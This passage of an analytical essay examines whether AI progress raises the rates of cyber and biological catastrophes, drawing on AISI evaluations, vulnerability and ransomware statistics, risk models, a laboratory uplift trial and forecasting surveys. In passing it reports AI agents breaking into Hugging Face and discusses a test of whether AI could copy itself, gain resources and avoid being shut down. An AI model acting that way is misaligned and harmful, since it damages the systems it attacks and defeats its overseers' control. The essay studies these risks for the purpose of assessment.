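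AISI fits one exponential curve to the leading models each time, so 8 months and 4.7 months are successive estimates of a trend, not rates before and after a dated break. The later estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out, and it is close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculates from METR's software tasks.

The test is now almost too easy to measure the newest models. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. Both worked under a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per task. AISI keeps the limit low so that it can compare old and new models, but a well-funded attacker could use far more tokens.

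AISI also runs longer exercises on simulated company networks. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second exercise, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. However, the model starts with access to the network, and nobody is defending the network. AISI says its evidence doesn't show how these skills would carry over to defended systems. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July exploited at least three previously unknown flaws, so agents can breach some real systems, but a single break-in is weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed.

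### Flaws found and flaws exploited

The sharpest break outside the test results is in the number of software flaws that companies report. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) counts the flaws that 21 organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, entered in a public register. In June 2026 these organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws, meaning those that score at least 7 out of 10 on a standard severity scale. That is over 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April.

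Epoch AI (2026) has since updated the figures. Changes to the register raised the old record from about 440 to about 490 and the June count to about 1,550, a little over three times the old record. July's count was about 2,500, five times the old record.

More disclosures of software flaws don't necessarily mean more danger, because the flaws existed before anyone reported them, and reporting one lets the maker write a fix for customers to install. Anthropic gave selected companies early access to Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws before criminals had a similar model, and OpenAI started a similar programme. But disclosure also tells attackers where to look, which puts people who are slow to install the fix at greater risk. Whether defenders benefit more than attackers therefore depends on how quickly they fix the flaws they find.

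By that measure, the first weeks were not encouraging. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* reports that by 22 May the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers had confirmed 1,726 of them, and the projects had fixed 97. AI had made the search much faster, but people still had to check each result and write, test and distribute the fix.

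The number of disclosures is also a poor measure of AI capability. Epoch AI notes that part of the rise may come from greater interest in looking for flaws. The count also depends on the register's rules. Epoch AI's *Cyber Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the example of Linux, whose developers gained the right to register its flaws in February 2024 and then made entries for thousands of bug fixes, so the count jumped even though the software had not become less safe.

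The number of flaws that attackers use matters more for harm. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counts 495 flaws for which evidence of attacks first appeared between January and June 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months. The number of newly published flaws grew by 45% over the same period. Attackers used about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, in line with 2024 and 2025. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about such attacks and so has no obvious reason to play them down.

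Attackers who discover flaws with AI have good reason to keep them secret, so their success should appear first among flaws exploited on or before the day of publication. These made up 23% of the 495, or about 116. Garrity's earlier *State of Exploitation 2026* counted 884 newly exploited flaws in all of 2025, of which 29% were in this group, or about 128 per half-year. So this group did not grow either, at least among detected attacks.

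The median time from a flaw's publication to the first known attack on it fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in early 2026. Attackers may have become faster, but a surge in new flaws could lower the median by itself, because a larger share of the flaws available to attackers would be recent.

Garrity also traced 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI's help. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. He concludes that the evidence so far doesn't support the alarm over AI-assisted discovery. That may be premature, because many of these flaws were new and, as he says, attacks often begin months or years after publication. The figures also stop in June, when only selected partners had Mythos Preview.

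A later figure is higher but still not clearly a break. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps its own, much shorter list of exploited flaws. According to SOCRadar's *CVE trends September 2026* (2026), CISA added 30 flaws in August 2026, compared with an average of 19 a month over three years. But it had added 32 in March 2025, more than a year before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

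### Ransomware

Ransomware gangs lock or steal an organisation's data and demand money, and many of them publish lists of their victims. The number of victims listed reached a record in the third quarter of 2026. The security company Check Point counted 2,830 (Help Net Security, *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*, 2026), the research firm Comparitech counted 2,627 (Coker, *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*, 2026), and Nord Security counted 2,894 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy*, 2026).

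The three counts are similar in level, but they differ in whether growth has sped up. Comparitech's count rose by 61% over the year, equivalent to about 13% a quarter, and by 27% in the latest quarter, which looks like an acceleration. Nord's count rose by 50% over the year, or about 11% a quarter, but by 8.6% in the latest quarter, so its growth doesn't appear to have sped up.

Nord explains the growth without mentioning AI. Police operations against several large gangs had held down the figures for 2025, so part of the increase is a recovery. A new gang called The Gentlemen attracted experienced criminals by letting them keep 90% of each ransom instead of the usual 70% to 80%. Some gangs have also stopped locking data and only steal it, which is quicker. Gangs still get in mainly through stolen passwords, accounts without two-factor authentication, and unpatched flaws. AI could be helping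 with any of these, for instance by writing more convincing emails to steal passwords. Comparitech suggests AI as a possible cause, but the timing fits Nord's explanation equally well.

Most entries are only claims by criminals. Victims had confirmed 247 of Comparitech's 2,627 attacks, or about 9%. In July, a gang called DeadLock published a batch of victims that seemed to come from older attacks. Some real attacks also go unconfirmed, because many companies prefer to keep quiet.

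The number of listed victims can also grow because fewer of them pay. Gangs threaten publication to get their money, so a victim who pays quickly may never appear on a list. If gangs attack 1,000 organisations every three months and list only those that refuse to pay, the list has 600 names when 40% pay and 750 when 25% pay. The second list is a quarter longer, though the number of attacks is the same. Help Net Security reports that the share who pay has been falling. One firm estimates that 28% of victims paid in 2025, the lowest rate on record, and another now puts the share below a quarter.

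A measure of harm weighted by ransom payments could have fallen in the latest quarter, even though the number of victims set a record. The average payment fell by 45%, to just over $1 million. Even if the number of paying victims grew by 27%, the larger of the two quarterly increases, total payments would have fallen by about 30%. The median payment rose by 167% to $400,000, so the typical payment grew while very large payments became rarer.

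Ransom payments understate the damage, because a company that refuses to pay may still lose weeks of business and spend heavily on repairs. Insurance claims would capture more of these costs, and they are based on documents rather than criminals' unverified statements. But they leave out uninsured victims, and insurers may take many months to settle a large claim, so claims data would be a slow way to detect a break.

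### SaferAI's risk models

None of these records shows how much damage a given improvement in AI should cause. The research group SaferAI has tried to estimate this directly. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of computer attacks, ranging from amateurs who send fraudulent emails to government agencies that steal secrets. Each adds the cost of an attack to the factor model described earlier:

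yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An attack fails if any necessary step fails, so its chance of success is the product of the chances of each step. Suppose an attack has six steps, and each works 70% of the time if the previous steps have worked. The attack succeeds 12% of the time. If AI raises every step to 80%, it succeeds 26% of the time, but if AI makes one step certain and leaves the other five unchanged, it succeeds only 17% of the time. Moderate help with every step can therefore be more dangerous than a large improvement in one.

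The team first used past cases and data from police, governments and security companies to model a world in which AI gives attackers no useful help. It then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular test problem. The problems came from Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real flaws from programmes that reward people for reporting them.

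Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached provided estimates for the model of ransomware attacks on small companies. Each expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI skill, making about 50 estimates, and give a range and a reason for each. They then discussed and revised their answers. This took so long that for the other eight models the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts and asked one human expert to look for implausible results. An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), had also used cybersecurity experts' estimates based on Cybench.

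To combine the estimates, a program repeatedly draws values at random from one expert's ranges, multiplies them, and records the total. The spread of the totals shows how uncertain the experts are about the yearly damage. With the best AI of October 2025, expected damage rose in seven of the nine models. It rose significantly further for a hypothetical AI system that could solve every problem in both benchmarks.

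Expected damage fell in the models for espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI of that time would slow down or mislead skilled attackers. Part of the fall was an artefact, because the experts gave narrower ranges than the starting estimates, which cut off some of the highest losses.

Human and simulated experts who worked on the model for small companies agreed closely on probabilities but not on quantities such as the number of attackers, for which the simulated experts gave values up to 70% lower. In some cases, the human estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated one. The humans also disagreed with each other, especially for quantities and harder test problems. One of them gave a figure that was a third of the starting value, which suggests that they had overlooked that value.

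The estimates could be too high because the models leave out new defences and assume that attackers can get around the safeguards on AI systems. Murray and colleagues justify leaving out new defences by saying that attackers probably adopt AI faster than defenders do, whereas Garrity expects defenders to gain more from early access to the best models. The estimates could also be too low because the experts were not asked separately about rare, enormous losses. Murray and colleagues recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions.

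A more basic limitation is that the models cannot test whether capability drives harm. As Murray and colleagues acknowledge, no objective data connect a benchmark score to any of the four factors, so the experts supply that connection. If the experts believe that better AI brings more damage, then a faster rise in scores will produce a faster rise in damage in the model. The models do make the assumed link between capability and harm precise, so critics can see which number they disagree with. Murray and colleagues would ideally use controlled experiments that compare attackers with and without AI.

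### A laboratory trial in biology

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in biology, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus that researchers commonly use to carry genes.

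The participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Judges assessed the results without knowing who had used AI. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The trial found no sign that AI helped novices finish, but few people finished in either group. Even if AI had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would more often than not have failed to find a statistically significant difference.

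In the group with AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the group without it, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks in the trial. They estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% chance that the effect is positive.

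An effect of this size could matter when several tasks must all succeed. If AI multiplies the chance of success at each of three tasks by 1.42, the chance of completing all three rises 2.9-fold. But the trial's completion rates showed no such rise. AI helped most with growing cells, where participants could ask for step-by-step instructions, and did poorly with assembling DNA, where it often gave them wrong sequences and materials. A single task that AI can't help with limits the chance of completing the whole chain, even if AI helps with the other tasks.

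The effect was smaller than benchmarks had suggested. Leading models were already outperforming experts on written biology tests, but those scores were a poor guide to what a beginner could do with a model in this kind of work. As the weeks passed, participants with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

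AISI found a much larger effect on planning, an earlier step. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, people without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus if they had AI as well as the internet. Both results can be true because a person can write a good plan and still lack the skill to carry it out.

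The trial tested AI models from mid-2025, and the best models have improved a great deal since. Better models may have removed the main obstacle if it was wrong answers about DNA, but they may have changed little if it was participants' lack of hands-on practice. Repeating the trial with current models would help distinguish between these explanations and give researchers a second data point for judging how the effect grows with capability.

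### What experts expect of an epidemic

Even a precise measure of laboratory success wouldn't give the chance of an attack, which also depends on how many people want to cause an epidemic and whether anyone stops them. Researchers have used surveys to account for these factors. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the largest survey. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting competitions estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed more than 100,000 people.

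The median expert put the chance of such an epidemic at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI could match the best team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Over ten years, these rates imply a 3% and a 14% chance of at least one such epidemic. The generalists gave similar answers. Similar medians are not evidence of wide agreement, because a median doesn't show how far apart the individual experts were.

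Most participants expected AI to reach this level only after 2030. But when the Institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. Taken at face value, the survey therefore implies that the danger is already five times the experts' baseline.

There is good reason not to take the 1.5% estimate at face value. An expert who imagines AI passing the test years ahead of schedule may also imagine that AI has become far better at everything else, in which case the estimate would describe that whole imagined world and not the effect of one test result. Hong and colleagues began their trial only two months after o3 had reached the required score. They used leading models from OpenAI and two other companies and found at most a modest benefit to novices. AI had therefore passed the test without much of what the experts may have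 expected to accompany it.

The answers to another question strengthen this doubt. The experts also considered a world in which AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, and their median estimate of the risk was 1.25%. That is slightly below their estimate for a good test score, although being able to make the virus is much closer to an attack. The gap is small and could be noise, but the survey seems to be better evidence that experts expect AI to raise the risk than of which abilities matter most.

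*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches a similar multiple by another method, combining past cases with expert judgement. In its scenario, AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year by the paper's estimate. These figures imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

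The laboratory trial is a rough check on that assumption. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without it. If AI had added 10 percentage points, about 13 of the 77 would have finished. So mid-2025 models probably did not have an effect that large on beginners over eight weeks. Graduates with more training and time might do better, and influenza may be harder or easier to make than the virus in the trial.

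The survey's result on safeguards is more hopeful. In the scenario where half of non-experts could make influenza, two measures together reduced the median risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, removing about nine tenths of the increase. Leading models would stay under their developers' control, with safeguards that are hard to get around, and companies that sell synthetic DNA would be legally required to check their customers and orders.

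The first measure looks hard to maintain because capabilities like those of the best models tend to become openly available within a year. The second doesn't depend on who has the AI, because an attacker would still need the DNA. Both results are experts' opinions about laws and safeguards that mostly did not exist at the time, so nobody has observed the reduction.

### Measured, judged and missing links

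| Link in the chain | Computer attacks | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on tests | Measured, but the newest models have nearly outgrown AISI's tasks | Measured |
| Success in realistic conditions | Measured on simulated networks without defenders | Measured in one large trial, with AI from mid-2025 |
| Number of people who try | Judged by experts | Judged by experts |
| Effect of defences | Partly measured, through fixes and exploited flaws | Judged by experts |
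| Actual harm | Counted, largely from criminals' claims | Too rare to count |
| Share of harm that AI causes | Missing | Missing |
| Relation of small events to large ones | Missing | Missing |

The two fields lack different evidence. In computer security, both test scores and harms have been recorded over time, but evidence connecting the two is missing. AISI plans to add active defences to its simulated networks, which would let it measure one more step between test scores and harm. If investigators also recorded whether attackers used AI in each real break-in, researchers could run several of the six tests set out earlier, such as checking whether harm rises first among the criminals who use the newest models.

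Even a complete account of ransomware would not tell us how often the largest attacks happen. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which applies SaferAI's method to both fields, defines a catastrophe as death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, a threshold taken from laws in California and New York. A billion dollars is nearly a thousand times the average ransom. An attack on that scale would probably have to hit a power grid or software that thousands of companies use, and the people able to do this may not be the ones who run ransomware gangs.

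Biology has no data series on harm. About 250 years would have to pass without a human-caused epidemic before the record favoured the survey's annual risk estimate of 0.3% over its estimate of 1.5% by 20 to 1. To get an answer sooner, researchers will have to study the earlier steps towards harm, by repeating the laboratory trial as models improve and counting how often DNA suppliers refuse suspicious orders.

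## What to do with the old frequency when the link is uncertain

Governments, insurers and AI companies cannot wait centuries for a record of catastrophes to build up. They need some other figure to use if AI has made past frequencies a less reliable guide.

### Doubting an estimate without replacing it

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways evidence can count against a belief. Suppose a wall looks red. If the painter says it is white, you have evidence for a different colour. If you notice a red lamp shining on it, you lose your reason for thinking the wall is red, but it may still be red. Pollock called the second kind of evidence undercutting.

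A break in the AI capability trend mainly weakens the reason for expecting catastrophes to continue at their past rate, without establishing a new rate.

Giving each past year less weight is one way to express this doubt. The 11 catastrophes Steinhardt counts since 1500 imply a rate of about 0.021 a year, and a standard statistical method gives a 90% range of 0.012 to 0.033. If each past year counts as a tenth of a year (a discount invented for illustration), the record is equivalent to 1.1 catastrophes in 52 years. The average rate is still 0.021, but the 90% range widens to between 0.0014 and 0.061.

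Someone who trusts the record less should also revise their estimate more after new evidence. If a catastrophe happened next year, the estimate would rise to 0.023 with the full record and to 0.039 with the discounted one.

The same doubt applies to low estimates. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that a trend fitted to the few deaths AI has caused would probably give a very low chance of extinction. But that trend would describe current AI, and people worry about future systems.

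### The arithmetic of partial belief

To get a new figure, a forecaster has to decide how likely the link is and how strong it would be. Let r be the old rate, w the probability that the break in capability passes through to the catastrophe rate, and m the number by which it would then multiply that rate. The rate is mr with probability w and still r with probability 1 − w, so the expected rate is

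(1 − w)r + wmr = r × (1 + w(m − 1)).

| Chance of the link (w) | Multiplier (m) | Expected rate, as a multiple of the old one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 10.9 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.99 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |

With the same 10% belief in the link, the expected rate could be eleven times the old one or almost the same. It depends on w and m, and a capability series measures neither. Another doubling of the ECI's slope would still leave both unknown.

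The last two rows cover the case where AI makes catastrophes rarer. A multiplier can be very large but can't go below zero, so possible rises tend to outweigh possible falls in the expected rate. If there is a 10% chance of a hundredfold rise and a 50% chance of a tenfold fall, the expected rate is 10.45 times the old one. If the possible rise is only twofold, the expected rate falls to 0.65 times the old one.

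The old rate limits how large the multiplier m can sensibly be. A hundredfold increase in Steinhardt's rate would mean two disasters a year that each kill 1% of humanity. For a kind of disaster that used to happen once in 10,000 years, the same increase would mean one per century, which is much easier to believe.

The expected rate also doesn't show how probability is spread across the possible rates. In the first row of the table, there is a 90% chance that the rate hasn't changed and a 10% chance that it is 100 times higher. Two people who both believe this could describe it differently, one saying that the rate has probably not changed and the other that the expected rate is about eleven times higher.

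For this reason, Bates warns in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that "means are misleading" when uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. Bates's best estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI is about 1.6%, but the essay emphasizes the whole distribution more, in which the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. In the online discussion, a reader objected to the essay's confidence in geometric means, which average the logarithms of the numbers. Bates replied that there was a reasonable argument for simple means too.

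The geometric mean of the multipliers in the first row is 1.6, while the simple mean is 10.9, so the choice between them matters a great deal. The simple mean is the right one for predicting the number of catastrophes. Out of 1,000 worlds with these odds, 900 would have the old rate and 100 would have a rate 100 times higher, so the expected total would be 10.9 times what it would be if they all had the old rate. The geometric mean is easier to justify for combining the opinions of several forecasters.

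Years without a catastrophe should gradually reduce w, the probability that the rate has risen. With an old rate of 0.001 a year and a possible hundredfold rise, ten such years would lower w from 10% to about 4%, and the expected rate from 10.9 to 4.9 times the old one. If the possible rise were only twofold, the same ten years would hardly change w.

### Large multipliers and invented numbers

Some people think a small chance of a large multiplier should dominate the estimate. It does in the first row of the table, where the one-in-ten case accounts for over 90% of expected catastrophes. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* argues that anyone who gives dangerous AI capabilities a middling probability should acknowledge it and not "pretend the probability is negligible because it's scary".

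This reasoning becomes suspect when someone offsets a tiny w with an enormous m. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of God's existence justifies belief because the stakes are infinite. In forecasting, the chance of a catastrophe next year can't exceed 1, so if w is one in a million, the link can add at most one in a million to that chance. Such a small probability can outweigh other considerations only when people also place an almost unlimited value on what would be lost, such as every human life that might ever exist.

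Narayanan and Kapoor object more broadly that nobody has grounds for choosing the numbers. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* lists three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count similar past events, but Narayanan and Kapoor see none for AI. The second is to derive it from a reliable theory, but the attempts they describe rest on guesses about how much computation the human brain performs, and don't address whether people would lose control of AI. That leaves personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

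A good track record doesn't solve this problem, because ordinary scoring barely penalizes forecasters for overestimating the probability of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything, but one never gives a figure below 1%. It would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that the other is better under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another. So a forecaster could give every proposed link between a new technology and catastrophe at least a 1% chance without noticeably hurting their score. With m = 100, that habit alone would roughly double the expected rate.

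*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, written in reply, defends probabilities as a way to see who is consistently right about AI progress, and as a complement to scenarios and qualitative predictions. This answers only part of the objection, because a good record on AI progress may not carry over to catastrophes. But refusing to choose numbers doesn't avoid the problem, because anyone who keeps using the old rate is acting as if w(m − 1) were zero, which also needs a justification.

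Others would keep the old base rate until data on harms show a change. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* takes a strong version of this view, arguing that humanity has never gone extinct, so the base rate of extinction is zero and estimates should start there. But zero times any multiplier is still zero, so no evidence about the strength of the link could change the estimate. A count of zero also does not establish a rate of zero. At 95% confidence, 300 years without an event are compatible with a rate of up to 1% a year.

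A more defensible version is to start from a small positive rate and wait for more data. This works well for frequent harms such as computer intrusions, but waiting can be dangerous for catastrophes. If the old rate is 0.001 a year and the new one might be 0.1, it takes about 30 quiet years for the record to favour the old rate by 20 to 1. If the new rate is the true one, there is a 95% chance of at least one catastrophe in that time.

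### The forecasting tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the largest attempt to quantify these dangers. The participants were 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with excellent short-term forecasting records. They worked in teams and had incentives to persuade each other.

The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%.

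Spread evenly over 78 years, the two catastrophe figures come to about 0.0016 and 0.0003 a year. Steinhardt's historical rate for disasters of roughly this size, from all causes, was 0.002 a year. So the median expert expected AI to add about 80% to the historical rate, and the median superforecaster about 14%. We can't work out w or m from these figures, because an 80% increase could come from a 10% chance of a ninefold rise or a 1% chance of an 81-fold rise.

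For natural plagues, participants in the forecasting tournament could start from base rates. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* puts the historical rate at about 25% per century, which forecasters could then adjust for better medicine, but teams still disagreed about which centuries to count. They had no comparable record for AI, and humanity's survival to 2100 would do little to settle the argument, since it would favour the superforecasters' extinction estimate over the experts' by a factor of only 1.03.

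The Institute ran a follow-up in April and May 2023 to find out why people disagreed so much. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the results. The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were worried about AI. They asked both groups for the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. After eight weeks of reading, debate and video calls, the sceptics' median had moved from 0.10% to 0.12% and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause of the disagreement.

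Both groups appealed to the past. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the many species that died out after more intelligent ones arrived, such as the large mammals that disappeared from most continents after humans came. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the worried group a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life very bad. But the worried group put most of that danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it more evenly, so much of the dispute was about the rate in this century.

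The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. Progress in many AI capabilities mattered little. The most useful question for reducing disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The median sceptic's estimate would be 1.0% if this happened and 0.1% if it didn't. So the sceptics would multiply their estimate by ten for a demonstrated dangerous ability, but they gave it only a 1% chance of appearing by 2030, compared with the worried group's 25%.

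The attack on Hugging Face showed some related skills, but breaking into a company's systems is easier than surviving repeated attempts to switch the agents off.

### How the superforecasters did on AI progress

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given the progress AI made on four benchmarks an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given it 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%.

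These misses weaken the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk to the extent that those estimates depended on slow progress. Some sceptics in the follow-up did argue that human-level AI was harder to build than experts thought and would take longer. But four benchmarks are a small sample, and a forecaster who misjudged test scores can still be right about how much harm the progress will cause. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had no clear relation to beliefs about existential risk.

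The results also offer some support for keeping the base rate. Individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that always predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend. The Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. A no-change rule does well on such questions until a break occurs, so its success is weak evidence of how to forecast after one.

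### Who bears the burden of proof

In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one reader argued that people who predict a departure from historical precedent have to explain why it will happen. This may be why the worried group relied on longer theoretical arguments. Another reader agreed but thought this was a poor excuse, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong and a forecaster gets no credit for defending a difficult position.

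That is a good reason to start with the base rate, but a forecaster's job is to give the most accurate number, regardless of who has the harder case to make. If the evidence undercuts the old frequency, presuming it still holds doesn't make it more accurate.

Decisions are different because mistakes in the two directions have different consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor say that those who want to restrict AI must justify doing so, since a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification they can reasonably accept. Supporters of precaution can reply that a society may not get a second chance after a catastrophe. Even the sceptics in the follow-up gave this reply some weight, and one of them thought the right policy response would be the same for a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as for a 25% chance.

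A researcher quoted by the AI critic Gary Marcus suggests starting with the decision and asking how high the probability would have to be to change it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the old rate is 0.0005 a year, and each of three precautions would cut the rate by a tenth. The table shows how strong someone who thinks the link has a 10% chance of being real would have to believe it is for each precaution to be worth its cost on average.

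| Yearly cost of the precaution | Rate at which it breaks even | Multiplier needed if w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.0001 | None: worthwhile at the old rate |
| $1 billion | 0.001 | 11 |
| $50 billion | 0.05 | 991 |

The cheapest precaution makes sense whether or not the link exists. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies of this kind, which help even if the risk from AI is negligible. The most expensive precaution makes sense only to someone who expects about one catastrophe every two years if the link holds, and few people would accept that rate. The dispute about w and m decides only whether to take the middle precaution, and that decision requires a view on whether m is above or below 11, not a precise estimate.

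The calculation assumes that the precaution works as intended. Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI development to increase existential risk. If they are right, even a restriction that sacrifices little could be a mistake. But a reader of their essay objected that uncertainty applies to both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk reliably, Narayanan and Kapoor also need evidence before they can say that restrictions would raise it.
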